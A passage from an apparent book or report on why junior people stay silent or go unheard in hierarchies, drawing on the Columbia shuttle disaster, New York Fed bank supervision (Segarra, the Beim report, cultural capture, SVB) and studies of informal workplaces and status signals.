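That afternoon Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal "wrong (and bordering on irresponsible)" and warning of "potentially grave hazards". He also cited the safety posters all over the building, which read, "If it's not safe, say so." He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but did not send it.

Rocha told the board that he did not want to jump the chain of command and that he would defer to management's judgement because he had already raised the matter with Shack. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported a different explanation from a NASA spokesman, who said Rocha had given the printout to a supervisor and had apparently held back from sending it more widely because of its tone. Both explanations involve rank, since one concerns going over a manager's head and the other concerns how an engineer may address his superiors. Neither includes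 fear of dismissal, but an employee might not volunteer that to investigators, and a spokesman would have even less reason to.

The next day Barbara Conte, in mission operations, offered to pursue the images through her own department. Rocha declined because he expected that the shuttle's managers would still have to approve the request, and he didn't think the team could change their minds without definitive data. His silence came from a sense of futility, after he had already spoken up and seen his request fail.

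### Meeting conduct

The Debris Assessment Team presented its findings at 7 a.m. on 24 January, to so many engineers that some had to stand in the hallway. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager who had heard the briefing, summarised it for Ham's meeting without the team's charts. He said the tiles could be significantly damaged, but that there was no sign heat would burn through the wing. He also said there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the foam's size, its angle and where it had hit.

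The transcript shows Ham turning McCormack's answers into a conclusion. She asked whether "no burn through" meant no catastrophic damage, and he agreed. When he added that an entire tile might be missing, she asked whether that would be "a turnaround issue only", meaning a repair between flights. The tile specialist Calvin Schomburg then gave his opinion, and people listening by phone complained that they could not hear him. Ham summarised what he had said, asked whether there were any questions and moved on. The official minutes do not mention the foam. Earlier in the meeting, another manager said he had already told the crew there were "no concerns".

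McCormack and Ham had not reversed the engineers' conclusion. The Debris Assessment Team's analysis also did not show a threat to the flight. Two days later, Rocha wrote that there was no safety issue, although he complained that Ham had wrongly believed the work was finished. On 27 January, a manager asked a group of engineers whether they agreed with the conclusion, and they all did. But most of those working on the problem still wanted images, because they knew how uncertain the analysis was.

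Much of the error was technical. The engineers used a computer model called Crater, which Boeing had tested on debris of up to three cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the full thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the model had exaggerated the damage from small pieces. They also spent little time on the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing, one of which the foam had broken. Images might have corrected either mistake, but more courtesy at Ham's meeting would not have.

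Some bad news also reached fewer people than good news. Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear specialist at another NASA centre, ran simulations of a landing with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide group of engineers in Houston, including Rocha, but the worst ones only to his own managers and a few others. He and a colleague had planned to use the simulator after hours because astronauts were training in it. The board criticised him for assuming he could not displace them.

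### Reputation, money and the schedule

In the Columbia case, status did not always match formal rank. Several managers relied on Schomburg, whom they regarded as the expert on the shuttle's heat protection and who thought images were unnecessary. He knew about tiles, but the board found that he was not an expert on the carbon panels and that nobody had questioned the extent of his expertise. This resembles the status generalisation among the student aviators. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, heard about the possible request for images and said he would defer to the shuttle's management. His deference had more to do with whose decision he thought it was than with a lack of rank.

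NASA's safety staff depended on the people they were checking. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA. The agency created the office, but each centre kept its own safety organisation. By 2003 the shuttle programme was paying those organisations for safety work, so its budget determined how much checking it received. One official in Texas held safety posts for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. Anyone holding those posts would have had the same conflict of interest, however confident they were.

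The schedule gave managers a reason not to find a problem. NASA headquarters had committed to launching a new section of the space station on 19 February 2004. A finding that falling foam was dangerous would have delayed the next shuttle flight, which Ham was due to help manage. At the meeting on 21 January she said she was mainly interested in whether the earlier justification for flying with foam loss had been good, and in an email that day she called that justification "lousy". She also worried that turning the shuttle to photograph it would interrupt the crew's experiments. The board said only that schedule pressure "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam.

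Ham also told the meeting that little could be done about damage in orbit, which would have made images nearly useless whatever the engineers' status. But according to CBS News, the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said NASA could have sent the shuttle Atlantis to rescue the crew if it had known early enough how bad the damage was. The managers had therefore turned down the images partly because of an assumption they had not tested.

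The board argued that an earlier Flight Readiness Review had made it harder to call the foam dangerous. Before the previous flight, the team responsible for the fuel tank had told the review that foam loss had never been a safety issue. Senior officials rebuked the team and insisted on the term "accepted risk", but they still let the shuttle fly. Anyone who later called foam dangerous would, in the board's view, be contradicting the programme's most rigorous review, in which many of the people concerned had taken part. One would expect this from Vaughan's account of Challenger, but it is the board's inference, and the engineers' own stated reasons were about reporting channels and the lack of proof.

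### The Navy comparison

The board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme for submarines and aircraft carriers, which sought out minority opinions and bad news. Reinartz and Ham allowed people to object when he asked whether anyone disagreed and she asked for questions. Under the Navy's approach, as the board described it, a manager would have had to seek out the engineer who was still unhappy.

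The board's main recommendation was to give technical and safety engineers formal authority over the requirements for a flight, including any decision to waive them, independently of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint on the O-rings. Rocha could have taken his request to people who did not have to meet a launch date, although they might still have asked him for proof.

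The Navy is at least as hierarchical as NASA, so if it does handle dissent better, a steep hierarchy can coexist with attention to bad news. But the board chose its examples because they were successful. Finding out whether independent engineers or a search for minority opinions made the difference would also require looking for organisations that had both and still had serious accidents. The Navy has also operated many similar reactors for decades and can often keep a ship in port if its safety is in doubt, whereas NASA had only a few shuttles and could not inspect Columbia on the ground once it was in orbit.

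The board did give figures for another organisation it used as a model, the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Those rockets failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent in the commercial sector. Independent checking may well have contributed to the lower rate, but the two groups probably also differed in their rockets, budgets and customers, so the figures don't show that checking accounts for the whole gap.

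The Navy set up SUBSAFE, a submarine safety programme that the board also praised, after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's nuclear programme has since had failures of its own. In 2007 the Navy dismissed the commander of the submarine USS Hampton after finding that crew members had skipped checks on the reactor's cooling water and falsified the records. In 2014 it removed more than 30 sailors for cheating on qualification tests at a nuclear training site. Neither case caused a reactor accident, but in both, lower-ranking people had concealed problems from a programme known for asking people to report them.

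## Bank examiners in New York: reviewers who deferred to the firms they reviewed

At NASA, the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to keep it in check. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they work for a regulator, not the bank, and the law requires the bank to give them the information they ask for. Their job is also to find fault, so an examiner who reports a problem is not overstepping her role, whereas a nurse who questions a surgeon may feel that she is.

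The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (New York Fed) is one of twelve regional banks that, with a Board of Governors in Washington, make up the US central bank. The New York Fed (2014) said that it had a dedicated team of examiners for each large firm. According to ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation that investigated these teams with the radio programme *This American Life*, generalists called relationship managers had offices inside the banks and brought in a specialist when a subject needed a closer look. In 2011 the New York Fed renamed the generalists "business-line specialists", asked them to study how the bank made its money, and moved the risk specialists into the banks too.

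The risk specialists now reported both to managers in their own field, such as credit or legal compliance, and to the senior New York Fed official at the bank, who also supervised the generalists.

Examiners who work inside a bank can learn about its activities sooner, but they still rely on its staff to tell them. On a Friday afternoon in January 2012, a Goldman Sachs official emailed the examiners based there about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander, and the deal closed that Sunday. Examiners have a legal right to demand documents, but they need to know which ones to ask for, and even then the bank can be slow to hand them over.

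### The Beim report

In the spring of 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim to find out why the institution had failed to see the financial crisis coming. Beim was a finance professor at Columbia University and a former Wall Street banker. Dudley gave him a team of eight senior staff and permission to ask anyone anything, on condition that the results stayed secret. They interviewed dozens of New York Fed employees.

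Beim's report described deference to the banks and to superiors within the New York Fed. Employees told him that supervisors had paid "excessive deference to banks" and so had been less forceful in finding problems and following up on them. Examiners feared making a mistake or contradicting their bosses. Managers made decisions by consensus, and each layer of vetting could soften a finding before it reached the bank. Risk specialists complained that relationship managers controlled access to "their" banks. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to remove the remark, and he refused.

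Beim's interviews record what employees believed about their workplace a few months after a disaster, when they had strong reason to look for someone to blame. He did not compare early drafts of examination findings with the final versions, which would have shown how much the vetting changed them. The employees' complaints are more credible, though, because they criticised their superiors to a team of senior colleagues.

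Beim recommended hiring expert examiners who would ask awkward questions, even at the risk of getting "disruptive personalities". He wanted managers to score employees each year on their willingness to speak up and contradict the boss. Dudley thanked Beim for the report but, according to Beim, never raised it with him again. The commission investigating the crisis made the report public in 2011, along with hundreds of other documents.

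### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

On 31 October 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance (helping banks follow the rules), and placed her at Goldman Sachs. Her manager was Johnathon Kim. The Fed's senior official there was Michael Silva, who had been one of the eight staff on Beim's team.

Kim told Segarra to examine whether Goldman had a firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, as judged against SR 08-08, a Federal Reserve guidance letter. By the spring of 2012 she had concluded that it did not. A Goldman executive had told examiners that there was "no one policy per se", and the executive responsible for managing conflicts said the bank had no definition of a conflict of interest. Segarra had asked for each division's policy as of 1 November 2011. The documents arrived in March, after two requests, and in two divisions the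 first policy dated from December. In April, compliance specialists from the teams at other banks agreed with her conclusion, according to Segarra and another examiner who was there.

In May, while Segarra was off sick, a business-line specialist pointed out to Silva that Goldman's published code of conduct had a section on conflicts of interest. Silva and his deputy, Michael Koh, then met Segarra, and Silva told her that she had to give up the view that Goldman had no policy. He asked why they could not say that Goldman had "basic pieces of a policy" and had to improve it dramatically. Segarra answered that, as a professional, she could not agree. She offered to go through the evidence with anyone, and said that her superiors could overrule her once she had submitted her findings. Silva dismissed her about a week later, on 23 May.

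We know what people said at these meetings because Segarra secretly taped about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and *This American Life* broadcast extracts in September 2014. Segarra, unlike her colleagues, knew she was being recorded, and journalists chose the extracts, but the tapes still contain people's actual words, which researchers can seldom get from a questionnaire.

Silva and Segarra disagreed partly over wording. Silva was willing to call the policy seriously inadequate, while Segarra held that a document so far below the standard was not a policy at all. Two compliance experts who had worked as examiners told ProPublica that the code of conduct would not count as a firm-wide policy under the guidance. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts and that Segarra's claim was plain wrong.

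The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra entirely because of her performance, and that its employees had several ways to express concerns. Some colleagues had complained that she was abrasive, and on the tapes she sometimes interrupts people, including her superiors. Another former examiner called her "a breath of fresh air". A week after the broadcast, Dudley said he completely stood behind the integrity of his supervision staff, as Bloomberg reported in *Is the New York Fed a Pushover for Big Banks?* (2014). An analyst quoted in the same report thought stories like Segarra's would resonate whether or not they were true.

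### Learning to sound less certain

Segarra had raised her concern repeatedly, in plain words and to the right people, but they did not take it up. Airlines teach first officers to speak up this way, but in February 2012 Kim advised her to do the reverse. He praised her work, then told her that people thought she had sharp elbows. He asked her to be less "conclusory" and to save the word "definitely" for consensus views. When she asked whether the alternative was being fired, he said he did not want to "even get there".

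Kim was asking the examiner to let the confidence of her wording depend on how many colleagues agreed with her. An examiner who followed this advice would have begun to hint, and readers of her findings could no longer have told how strong her own evidence was. Kim seems to have meant the advice kindly, and an examiner who offends everyone may well find that nobody helps her. Fear of dismissal was also plainly present, and that fear alone could have kept anyone quiet after such a conversation.

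The Santander deal shows how the whole team dealt with a firm it distrusted. Santander paid Goldman a fee, which Silva put at $40 million, to hold some of its shares in a Brazilian subsidiary for a few years. This made Santander's finances look stronger when European regulators were demanding more capital. Silva considered the deal "legal but shady". He told his team he wanted to keep Goldman's executives nervous, but the New York Fed's general counsel had already warned him not to claim powers the Fed did not have.

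Segarra had found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to get the New York Fed's "no objection" before going ahead with the deal. At the meeting, a Goldman executive said that the clause was there for the bank's benefit, and the regulators moved on. Afterwards one examiner worried that pressing too hard might discourage Goldman from disclosing such deals in future, and suggested telling the bank not to mistake the team's curiosity for criticism. At a later meeting, Segarra said that Goldman might have skipped checks against money laundering, which could have given the team grounds for something stronger than a letter of concern. According to ProPublica, the group ignored her.

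She came to feel that the New York Fed treated holding a meeting as a form of action. Beim had noticed the same thing about the years before the crisis, when officials sat through long presentations on growing risks that ended without anyone proposing what to do next. Such meetings fit Trice and Beyer's account of rites that reassure members that someone is dealing with a problem. Silva thought the Santander meetings had been worthwhile, because senior executives had apologised and would "think twice" next time. He may have been right, though the tapes do not show whether the team ever sent the letter.

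Segarra was not the only one to complain. In ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan*, Kim tells her that managers on the JPMorgan Chase team had blocked examiners' access to information about the bank and restricted their inquiries. Those examiners apparently depended on both their managers and the bank for information.

### How the lawsuit ended

Segarra sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013 under a law that protects employees of banking agencies who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including a possible violation of a "law or regulation". The judge dismissed the case in April 2014 without deciding whose account was true, because at that stage the court had to assume that Segarra's factual claims were correct and ask whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

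In *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York decided that whistleblower law did not protect Segarra. A bank that fell short of SR 08-08 had not violated a law or regulation, because SR 08-08 was guidance without the force of law. Segarra's refusal to change a finding was not protected either, because the law protects people who disclose information. The judge added that a request to change a finding could still be useful evidence of why an employer had dismissed someone.

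In September 2015 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of Segarra's lawsuit. In *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y* (2015), the judges also agreed that she could not sue her three superiors personally, and called her argument on that point "quite silly". In a separate order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), the court disposed of her claim against the New York Fed.

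Much of an examiner's work is judging whether a bank's controls are good enough, often against guidance like SR 08-08. Under the ruling, the law protects examiners who report a broken regulation but may not protect those who report weak controls, even though weak controls can be the earlier warning.

### Cultural capture

Economists use "regulatory capture" for cases where an industry steers its regulator away from the public interest and towards its own. In the traditional theory, the regulator gives way for some material gain. James Kwak, a law professor, proposed an additional route. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argued that regulators can come to share an industry's view of the world through ordinary social pressures, without anyone being corrupt. He described three of these pressures:

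- **Identity:** regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as belonging to their own group.
- **Status:** they are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as socially, economically or intellectually above them.
- **Relationships:** they are more likely to adopt the positions of people in their social networks.

Kwak's example of identity is a visit to a large financial institution in 2010 by staff setting up a new consumer protection agency. A company executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. The person worked for the bank's regulator, but replied, "No, I'm one of you."

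The evidence on status comes mostly from laboratory experiments. In one, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly on the basis of a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. Kwak argues that bankers had stronger claims to status. They were very rich, they gave large sums to universities and concert halls, and Nobel laureates backed their mathematical models. A regulator who could not follow the mathematics might reasonably trust the laureates, but he could also enjoy the prestige of holding an up-to-date theory.

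Raghuram Rajan's high status as a finance scholar does not seem to have protected him when he disagreed with the prevailing view. In 2005 he told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior economists criticised him strongly, and the Fed's policy did not change.

Kwak (2013) concedes in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided a policy. He writes that the hard part is distinguishing it from ideology, since a regulator may simply believe in free markets. Career prospects are another complication. From 2009 to mid-2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists. A regulator who expects to follow them has a financial reason to please the industry, but is also likely to see its lobbyists as people like herself.

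The explanations do predict different things, so in principle evidence could separate them.

| Explanation | Why the regulator favours the bank | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Bribes, or an agency that needs the bank's fees | Leniency follows the payments, and stops when they stop |
| Career prospects | Hope of a better-paid job in the industry | Examiners who cannot take such a job are stricter |
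| Information | The bank supplies the facts, or more of them than staff can check | Examiners become stricter when they get independent data or more staff |
| Cultural capture | The examiner admires, knows or identifies with the bankers | With the same facts and no job in prospect, examiners are more lenient towards prestigious or familiar bankers |
| Ideology | The examiner already believed in light regulation | Examiners' views are the same on arrival as after years at the bank |

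Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi came close to such a test in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014). Federal and state regulators take turns examining many of the same American banks on a fixed schedule. Federal regulators lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state regulators did. The researchers found no support for the idea that state regulators were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They linked the difference to how much weight each regulator gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to resources. The study shows that a bank's rating can depend on who examines it, but it did not measure identity or admiration.

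Cultural capture explains the behaviour of some of Goldman's supervisors better than that of others. The examiner who worried about seeming critical may have wanted to stay on good terms with people he saw every day, although he may also have wanted to protect a source of information. Silva does not sound like an admirer of the bank. He had been present when bankers discussed rescuing Lehman Brothers in 2008, and told his team how disappointed he was that Goldman's executives "weren't thinking as Americans". He also remembered being physically sick with fear that week. Segarra alleged that Silva worried Goldman would "explode" if its clients learned about its conflicts policy. Fear of causing a panic may lead a supervisor to go easy on a bank even if he dislikes it.

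Career prospects do not fully explain the dispute. Segarra had interviewed for jobs at Goldman, three times according to the bank and four by her own count, yet she was the team's harshest critic of the bank. Goldman evidently mentioned the interviews to suggest that she held a grudge.

### What the Federal Reserve changed

The 2011 reorganisation followed part of Beim's advice by putting expert examiners like Segarra inside the banks. But it did not settle whether they or the business-line specialists had the final say. At a meeting in January 2012, one of Segarra's fellow specialists said it was still a struggle to find out.

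The Federal Reserve had also begun in 2010 to move control of the largest banks' supervision from New York to a committee coordinated by the Board in Washington, and it published a description of this structure in 2015. Examiners from several regional Reserve Banks contributed to decisions on a firm like Goldman, which made it harder for one local team to settle a finding by itself. But the committee also increased the number of people who had to agree, and Beim had identified the search for consensus as part of the problem.

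In November 2014, two months after the broadcast, the Board announced a review of whether senior officials were hearing about disagreements among examiners, and asked its inspector general to examine the same question. The inspector general reported in 2016 that employees' willingness to share their views varied between regional banks and between teams at the same bank. Edmondson had found similar variation among factory teams within one hierarchy. A new committee in Washington would not by itself change how a team leader reacts to bad news.

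Kwak later told ProMarket in an interview that he thought cultural capture had become less common. That would fit his theory, because the crisis had damaged the bankers' prestige. If that was the reason, some of the improvement could disappear once their reputation recovered.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had been supervising it. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve Board's vice chair for supervision, led a review, which the Board published seven weeks later.

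When the bank failed, examiners had 31 unresolved supervisory findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 they had criticised its plans for coping with a loss of deposits, but they kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory. In August 2022 they lowered their rating of its management and began preparing an enforcement agreement, which they had not completed seven months later. They also planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, which had caused much of the damage, but the bank failed first.

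Barr's review blamed the bank's own managers but also concluded that supervisors had not made them fix known problems quickly enough. Staff said in interviews that they had felt pressure in recent years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before reaching a conclusion. They had picked this up from discussions and from watching how others behaved, as no written policy required it. Morrison and Milliken wrote that beliefs about the danger of speaking up spread in much the same way. Like the engineers at Morton Thiokol, the examiners faced a demand for proof that was hard to satisfy before the damage occurred.

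Barr had been in his post only since July 2022, so a review that put part of the blame on earlier policy was convenient for him. His predecessor, Randal Quarles, disputed that policy under him had weakened supervision. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, similarly found that regulators had not escalated their actions in time. Neither inquiry could show that faster escalation would have saved the bank.

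Status may have contributed, but the evidence for it is thin. The bank's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed until the day his bank failed. Federal Reserve rules keep such directors out of supervision, so he had no formal authority over the examiners. It is unclear whether his position made anyone more hesitant, and Kwak thought this kind of question would be almost impossible to answer. The staff said they needed more proof and more agreement, which is enough to explain much of the delay.

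### Where to put the reviewer

Moving examiners out of the banks would reduce the daily contact that makes criticism awkward, but examiners would also learn less about the banks. The Conversation's *Banking tail often wags the Fed's regulatory dog* argues that financial markets change too fast for regulators to supervise from written rules alone, so they need a close relationship with bankers and cannot avoid some cultural capture. As a compromise, the New York Fed tried to move examiners to a different bank every few years. This limits personal loyalty, though examiners still work among bankers after moving from, say, Goldman to JPMorgan.

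In the Goldman case, working away from the bank did not make New York Fed staff bolder. Silva had an office at Goldman and wanted to challenge the Santander deal, while the general counsel who restrained him did not work there. According to Silva, lawyers at the New York Fed had also decided that Goldman had a conflicts policy. They may have been right about the law, but moving Segarra to headquarters without changing anything else would have put her closer to the people who disagreed with her.

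The more promising change is to let examiners file findings under their own names and require managers to record any objection separately. Segarra was willing to be overruled after she had submitted her conclusion, which would have left a record of what she found, who rejected it and why. Silva wanted her to change it first, so his superiors would have received a finding on which everyone appeared to agree, much as NASA's senior managers received readiness papers that did not mention the O-rings. Kwak suggests that agencies appoint internal "devil's advocates" and let outsiders review their analysis. Separate records would give both groups more evidence to consider. Managers would still control promotions and dismissals, so an examiner might soften the finding before filing it.

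## An informal engineering company: rank without uniforms or titles

Some companies try to do without the signs of rank that identify an airline captain or a surgeon. Staff use first names and dress alike, and managers tell them to argue with anyone, including the managers. If junior people keep quiet because of status markers, they should raise safety concerns more readily in a company like this.

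The best-known study of such a company is the sociologist Gideon Kunda's *Engineering Culture* (1992, revised 2006), which describes the engineering division of a large American high-tech corporation he called Tech. Kunda observed everyday interactions and company rituals, interviewed employees in depth and collected the company's own texts. He did the research in the 1980s and submitted it as a doctoral thesis at MIT in 1987. His subject was management control, not safety, so he did not count how many warnings were lost. The book is useful here because it describes how a company can influence what people are willing to say without giving them orders.

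### Control without orders

Tech's management claimed to offer an informal, flexible and non-authoritarian workplace that rewarded initiative and creativity. Popular management books admired it. According to Kunda's short account of his book (1995), the official story was that the culture drove employees to peaks of corporate performance and personal fulfilment.

Kunda argued that the informality hid what he called normative control, in which management tries to shape what employees believe and feel so that they want to do what the company needs. A supervisor with a stopwatch controls only what a worker does, while normative control also affects what she thinks a good engineer would do.

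Talking About Organizations' *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a podcast episode about the book, points out the irony that Tech officially prized autonomy, but its rewards and penalties favoured one kind, in which people drove themselves extremely hard, often seriously harming their lives outside work. The presenters did not conclude that normative control is always bad, and it could either help or harm safety. An engineer who feels personally responsible for a product may report a fault that she could have overlooked. But if she has learned that committed people deliver on time, she may treat her own doubt as a lack of commitment and say nothing. Nobody would have threatened her, so a questionnaire about fear of punishment would not detect the reason for her silence.

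### Presentations, irony and a joke about heating

Kunda called one of his chapters "Presentational Rituals: Talking Ideology". Presentations and team meetings pass on information, but they also show newcomers how employees are supposed to talk, which makes them rituals in the sense used in the opening section. The ideology people voiced at Tech was about openness.

In a company that prides itself on argument, people expect objections, so an objection stands out less than a contractor's unexpected "no-go" did in a NASA review before a shuttle launch. A manager can thank the objector for showing the right spirit and move to the next slide. People can then take the objection as evidence that the culture is working, although nobody has answered it.

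The sociologist W. Richard Scott, in a comment quoted by Kunda's publisher, observed that Tech's staff recognised the manipulation and that it affected them anyway. A reviewer in *Sloan Management Review*, quoted by the bookseller Fishpond, described the usual response as irony, or "acceptance and detachment at the same time".

Irony can keep a safety concern from being escalated. Suppose a vice-president in jeans and trainers, whom everyone calls Dave, is presenting the schedule for a new computer to thirty engineers. His last slide reads "Tell me I'm wrong". A junior engineer has found that the power supply runs far hotter than its design allows, and she thinks some of the machines could catch fire. She puts up her hand and says, "At least customers will save on heating." Everyone laughs, including Dave, who says this is why he loves working here and then takes a question about staffing.

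The engineer has mentioned the heat to thirty people, including the one who can delay the machine, but nobody has asked how hot the power supply gets or whether it is dangerous. If Dave thought she was making fun of the machine's electricity consumption, he doesn't know he was warned. If he understood her, laughing let him avoid both delaying the machine and overruling her in public. The joke also protected her, because she could have taken it back if the room had gone quiet.

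A joke therefore has the same weakness as a first officer's hint. It may be even easier to leave unanswered, because laughter is a complete and friendly response to a joke, while a captain's silence after a hint is at least awkward. But someone who would never have said "I object" has raised the subject, and one question from Dave ("How hot?") would turn her joke into a proper warning.

The reviewer in *Sloan Management Review* concluded that irony makes a culture like Tech's undermine itself. Irony may well weaken management's influence over what people believe, but it does not require anyone to make a decision about a power supply.

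Kunda's book is one observer's account of one company. His *Reflections on becoming an ethnographer* traces the study to formative moments in his own life, and someone with a different history might have noticed different things at Tech. Ethnography is a good way to discover that people can both mock a slogan and live by it, but learning whether engineers at Tech withheld more than engineers at a formal company would have required studying both companies.

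### Reading rank in casual clothes

Relaxed behaviour was a mark of high rank on the wards Goffman observed, where doctors sprawled in their chairs and attendants did not.

Bellezza, Gino and Keinan (2013), in *The Red Sneakers Effect*, tested whether casual clothes can work the same way. They first scored the clothing of 76 people at an academic conference from 0 to 4 for formality, giving one point each for a blazer, a button-down shirt or dress, formal trousers and dress shoes. Researchers with more publications in leading journals dressed less formally (a correlation of −0.53), and neither gender nor years since their doctorate explained the link.

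Bellezza and colleagues then asked some participants to judge an imaginary stranger who followed the local norm, and others to judge one who broke it. The table gives the average ratings of status, or of status and competence combined, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Situation | Norm-breaker | Conformer |
|---|---|---|
| A customer enters a luxury boutique in gym clothes, or in a dress and fur coat; shop assistants judge | 4.9 | 3.8 |
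| The same customer; women at a railway station judge | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| A professor at a top-tier university wears a T-shirt and beard, or a tie and no beard | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| The same professor, at a university of unstated quality | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| A guest wears a red bow tie to a black-tie party, or a black one | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| The same guest, who did not mean to depart from the dress code | 4.0 | 4.2 |
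| A student in a business competition uses his own slide design, or the official one | 5.0 | 4.2 |

Unconventional behaviour raised a person's status only when the setting had a norm, the observer knew the setting, and the breach looked deliberate. One of the Milan shop assistants explained that "wealthy people sometimes dress very badly to demonstrate superiority". The women at the station had similar incomes to the shop assistants but did not know how the boutiques' best customers dressed. They lowered their status ratings by 2.2 points for gym clothes, twice as much as the shop assistants raised theirs.

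Bellezza and colleagues think observers take a deliberate breach of a norm as a sign of autonomy, because someone who ignores the dress code can presumably do so without serious consequences. In the bow-tie and slide experiments, participants rated the norm-breaker as freer to do what he liked, and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in status. However, participants rated his status and his freedom in the same questionnaire, so they may have decided that he was important and inferred that he could do what he liked. The evidence that intention matters is also rather weak, because the relevant test only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

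Ratings in the slide experiment also depended on how much participants cared about being different from others. Those who cared a lot rated the unconventional student much higher, while those who cared little gave him no significant advantage.

The classroom study that gave the effect its name is weaker evidence than the experiments. A professor taught a 90-minute class to business executives in red Converse trainers, and afterwards they rated her standing among her colleagues. The main analysis covered 59 men. Those who had owned shoes in a distinctive colour gave her 5.6, and the others gave her 5.1. Ten executives had not noticed the trainers. The researchers also had no group rate her in ordinary shoes, so the result does not show that the trainers raised her status with anyone.

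The professor was Francesca Gino, according to the researchers' own summary in Quartz. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after allegations of data fraud. *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*, in The Harvard Crimson, described the penalty as having no known precedent there since at least the 1940s. Gino denies any misconduct (Byrne, 2025, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). The Many Co-Authors project asked her collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from. Both of her co-authors on the red-sneakers paper replied, and the project attributes none of the paper's six studies to her, though its organisers have not checked the answers. The paper also grew out of Bellezza's dissertation rather than Gino's own work. There is therefore no specific reason to reject it, but an independent replication would be more useful than usual.

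### Who can afford to break the norm

In a company where everyone dresses casually, clothes don't show rank. People can still work out who matters, but from signs that take longer to learn, such as who ignores the company's slide template, who arrives late without apologising or whose half-finished idea gets a full discussion. Someone who has worked there for ten years reads these signs easily, but a new engineer may not realise that the man in the torn jumper runs the division. Without uniforms to show her whom to tell, she may take her safety warning to someone who only looks important.

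She may also misjudge what she can get away with. Bellezza and colleagues cite the psychologist Edwin Hollander, who proposed in 1958 that members of a group build up credit as others come to think well of them. This credit lets them behave unconventionally without being punished, and high-status people have plenty of it. If a newcomer behaves the same way, colleagues may assume that she doesn't know the rules, and in the experiments people who broke a rule unintentionally gained nothing from it.

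If dissent draws on the same credit, a company that tells everyone to argue gives all its staff the same permission, but they don't face the same risk in using it. The founder risks very little by calling a product dangerous, while an engineer in her second month risks being remembered for it, particularly if she turns out to be wrong.

The experiments did not test this extension of the theory. They dealt with bow ties and slide backgrounds, and Bellezza and colleagues deliberately left out behaviour that people would find offensive. They suggested that observers may have a "range of acceptance", outside which breaking a norm no longer brings status. Telling thirty colleagues that the vice-president's machine is a fire hazard may well fall outside that range. The participants were also judging strangers who had no power over them, while Dave would be judging someone who had just threatened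 his schedule.

### Elites that nobody appointed

Tech companies still had managers, however they dressed. Some groups try to have no leaders at all. The activist Jo Freeman wrote the classic criticism of such groups in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (1970). She was writing about women's liberation groups in the United States, many of which rejected official positions and formal rules because they associated them with domination.

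Freeman argued that every group has a structure. Members can choose only whether to have a formal one, because an informal one will develop either way and become the basis for an elite. Such an elite may be just a few friends who talk between meetings and have mostly agreed by the time everyone else arrives, and Freeman stressed that this is not a conspiracy. She thought the idea of structurelessness hid this power, and observed that the idea's strongest supporters in the women's movement were usually the most powerful members, whether or not they were aware of their power.

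Freeman proposed making the rules for decisions explicit and open to everyone. She thought this would keep the informal structure from dominating and give other members a way to challenge it, though she did not expect it to abolish that structure. When a group with an informal elite believes it has no structure, nobody can try to limit the elite's power, because the group does not officially recognise that power.

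Carmen Segarra lost her dispute at the New York Fed, but because the Fed had a formal structure, she knew who had told her to change her finding, could ask him to overrule her openly, and could later name him in a lawsuit. Suppose instead that three old friends at an informal company decide over lunch that the power supply is probably fine. The engineer who raised the problem would not know they had made a decision, so she could not appeal against it. If a machine caught fire, an investigator would find no record that anyone had considered the danger.

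Commons Library's *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, a review of the essay for campaigners, turns its argument into questions any group can ask itself. Can outsiders find out when the group will make a decision? Does more of the debate happen outside meetings than in them? Can someone without social connections easily see how to get involved? A company could check how it handles warnings in the same way, by asking where people settled the last few serious ones and who was there.

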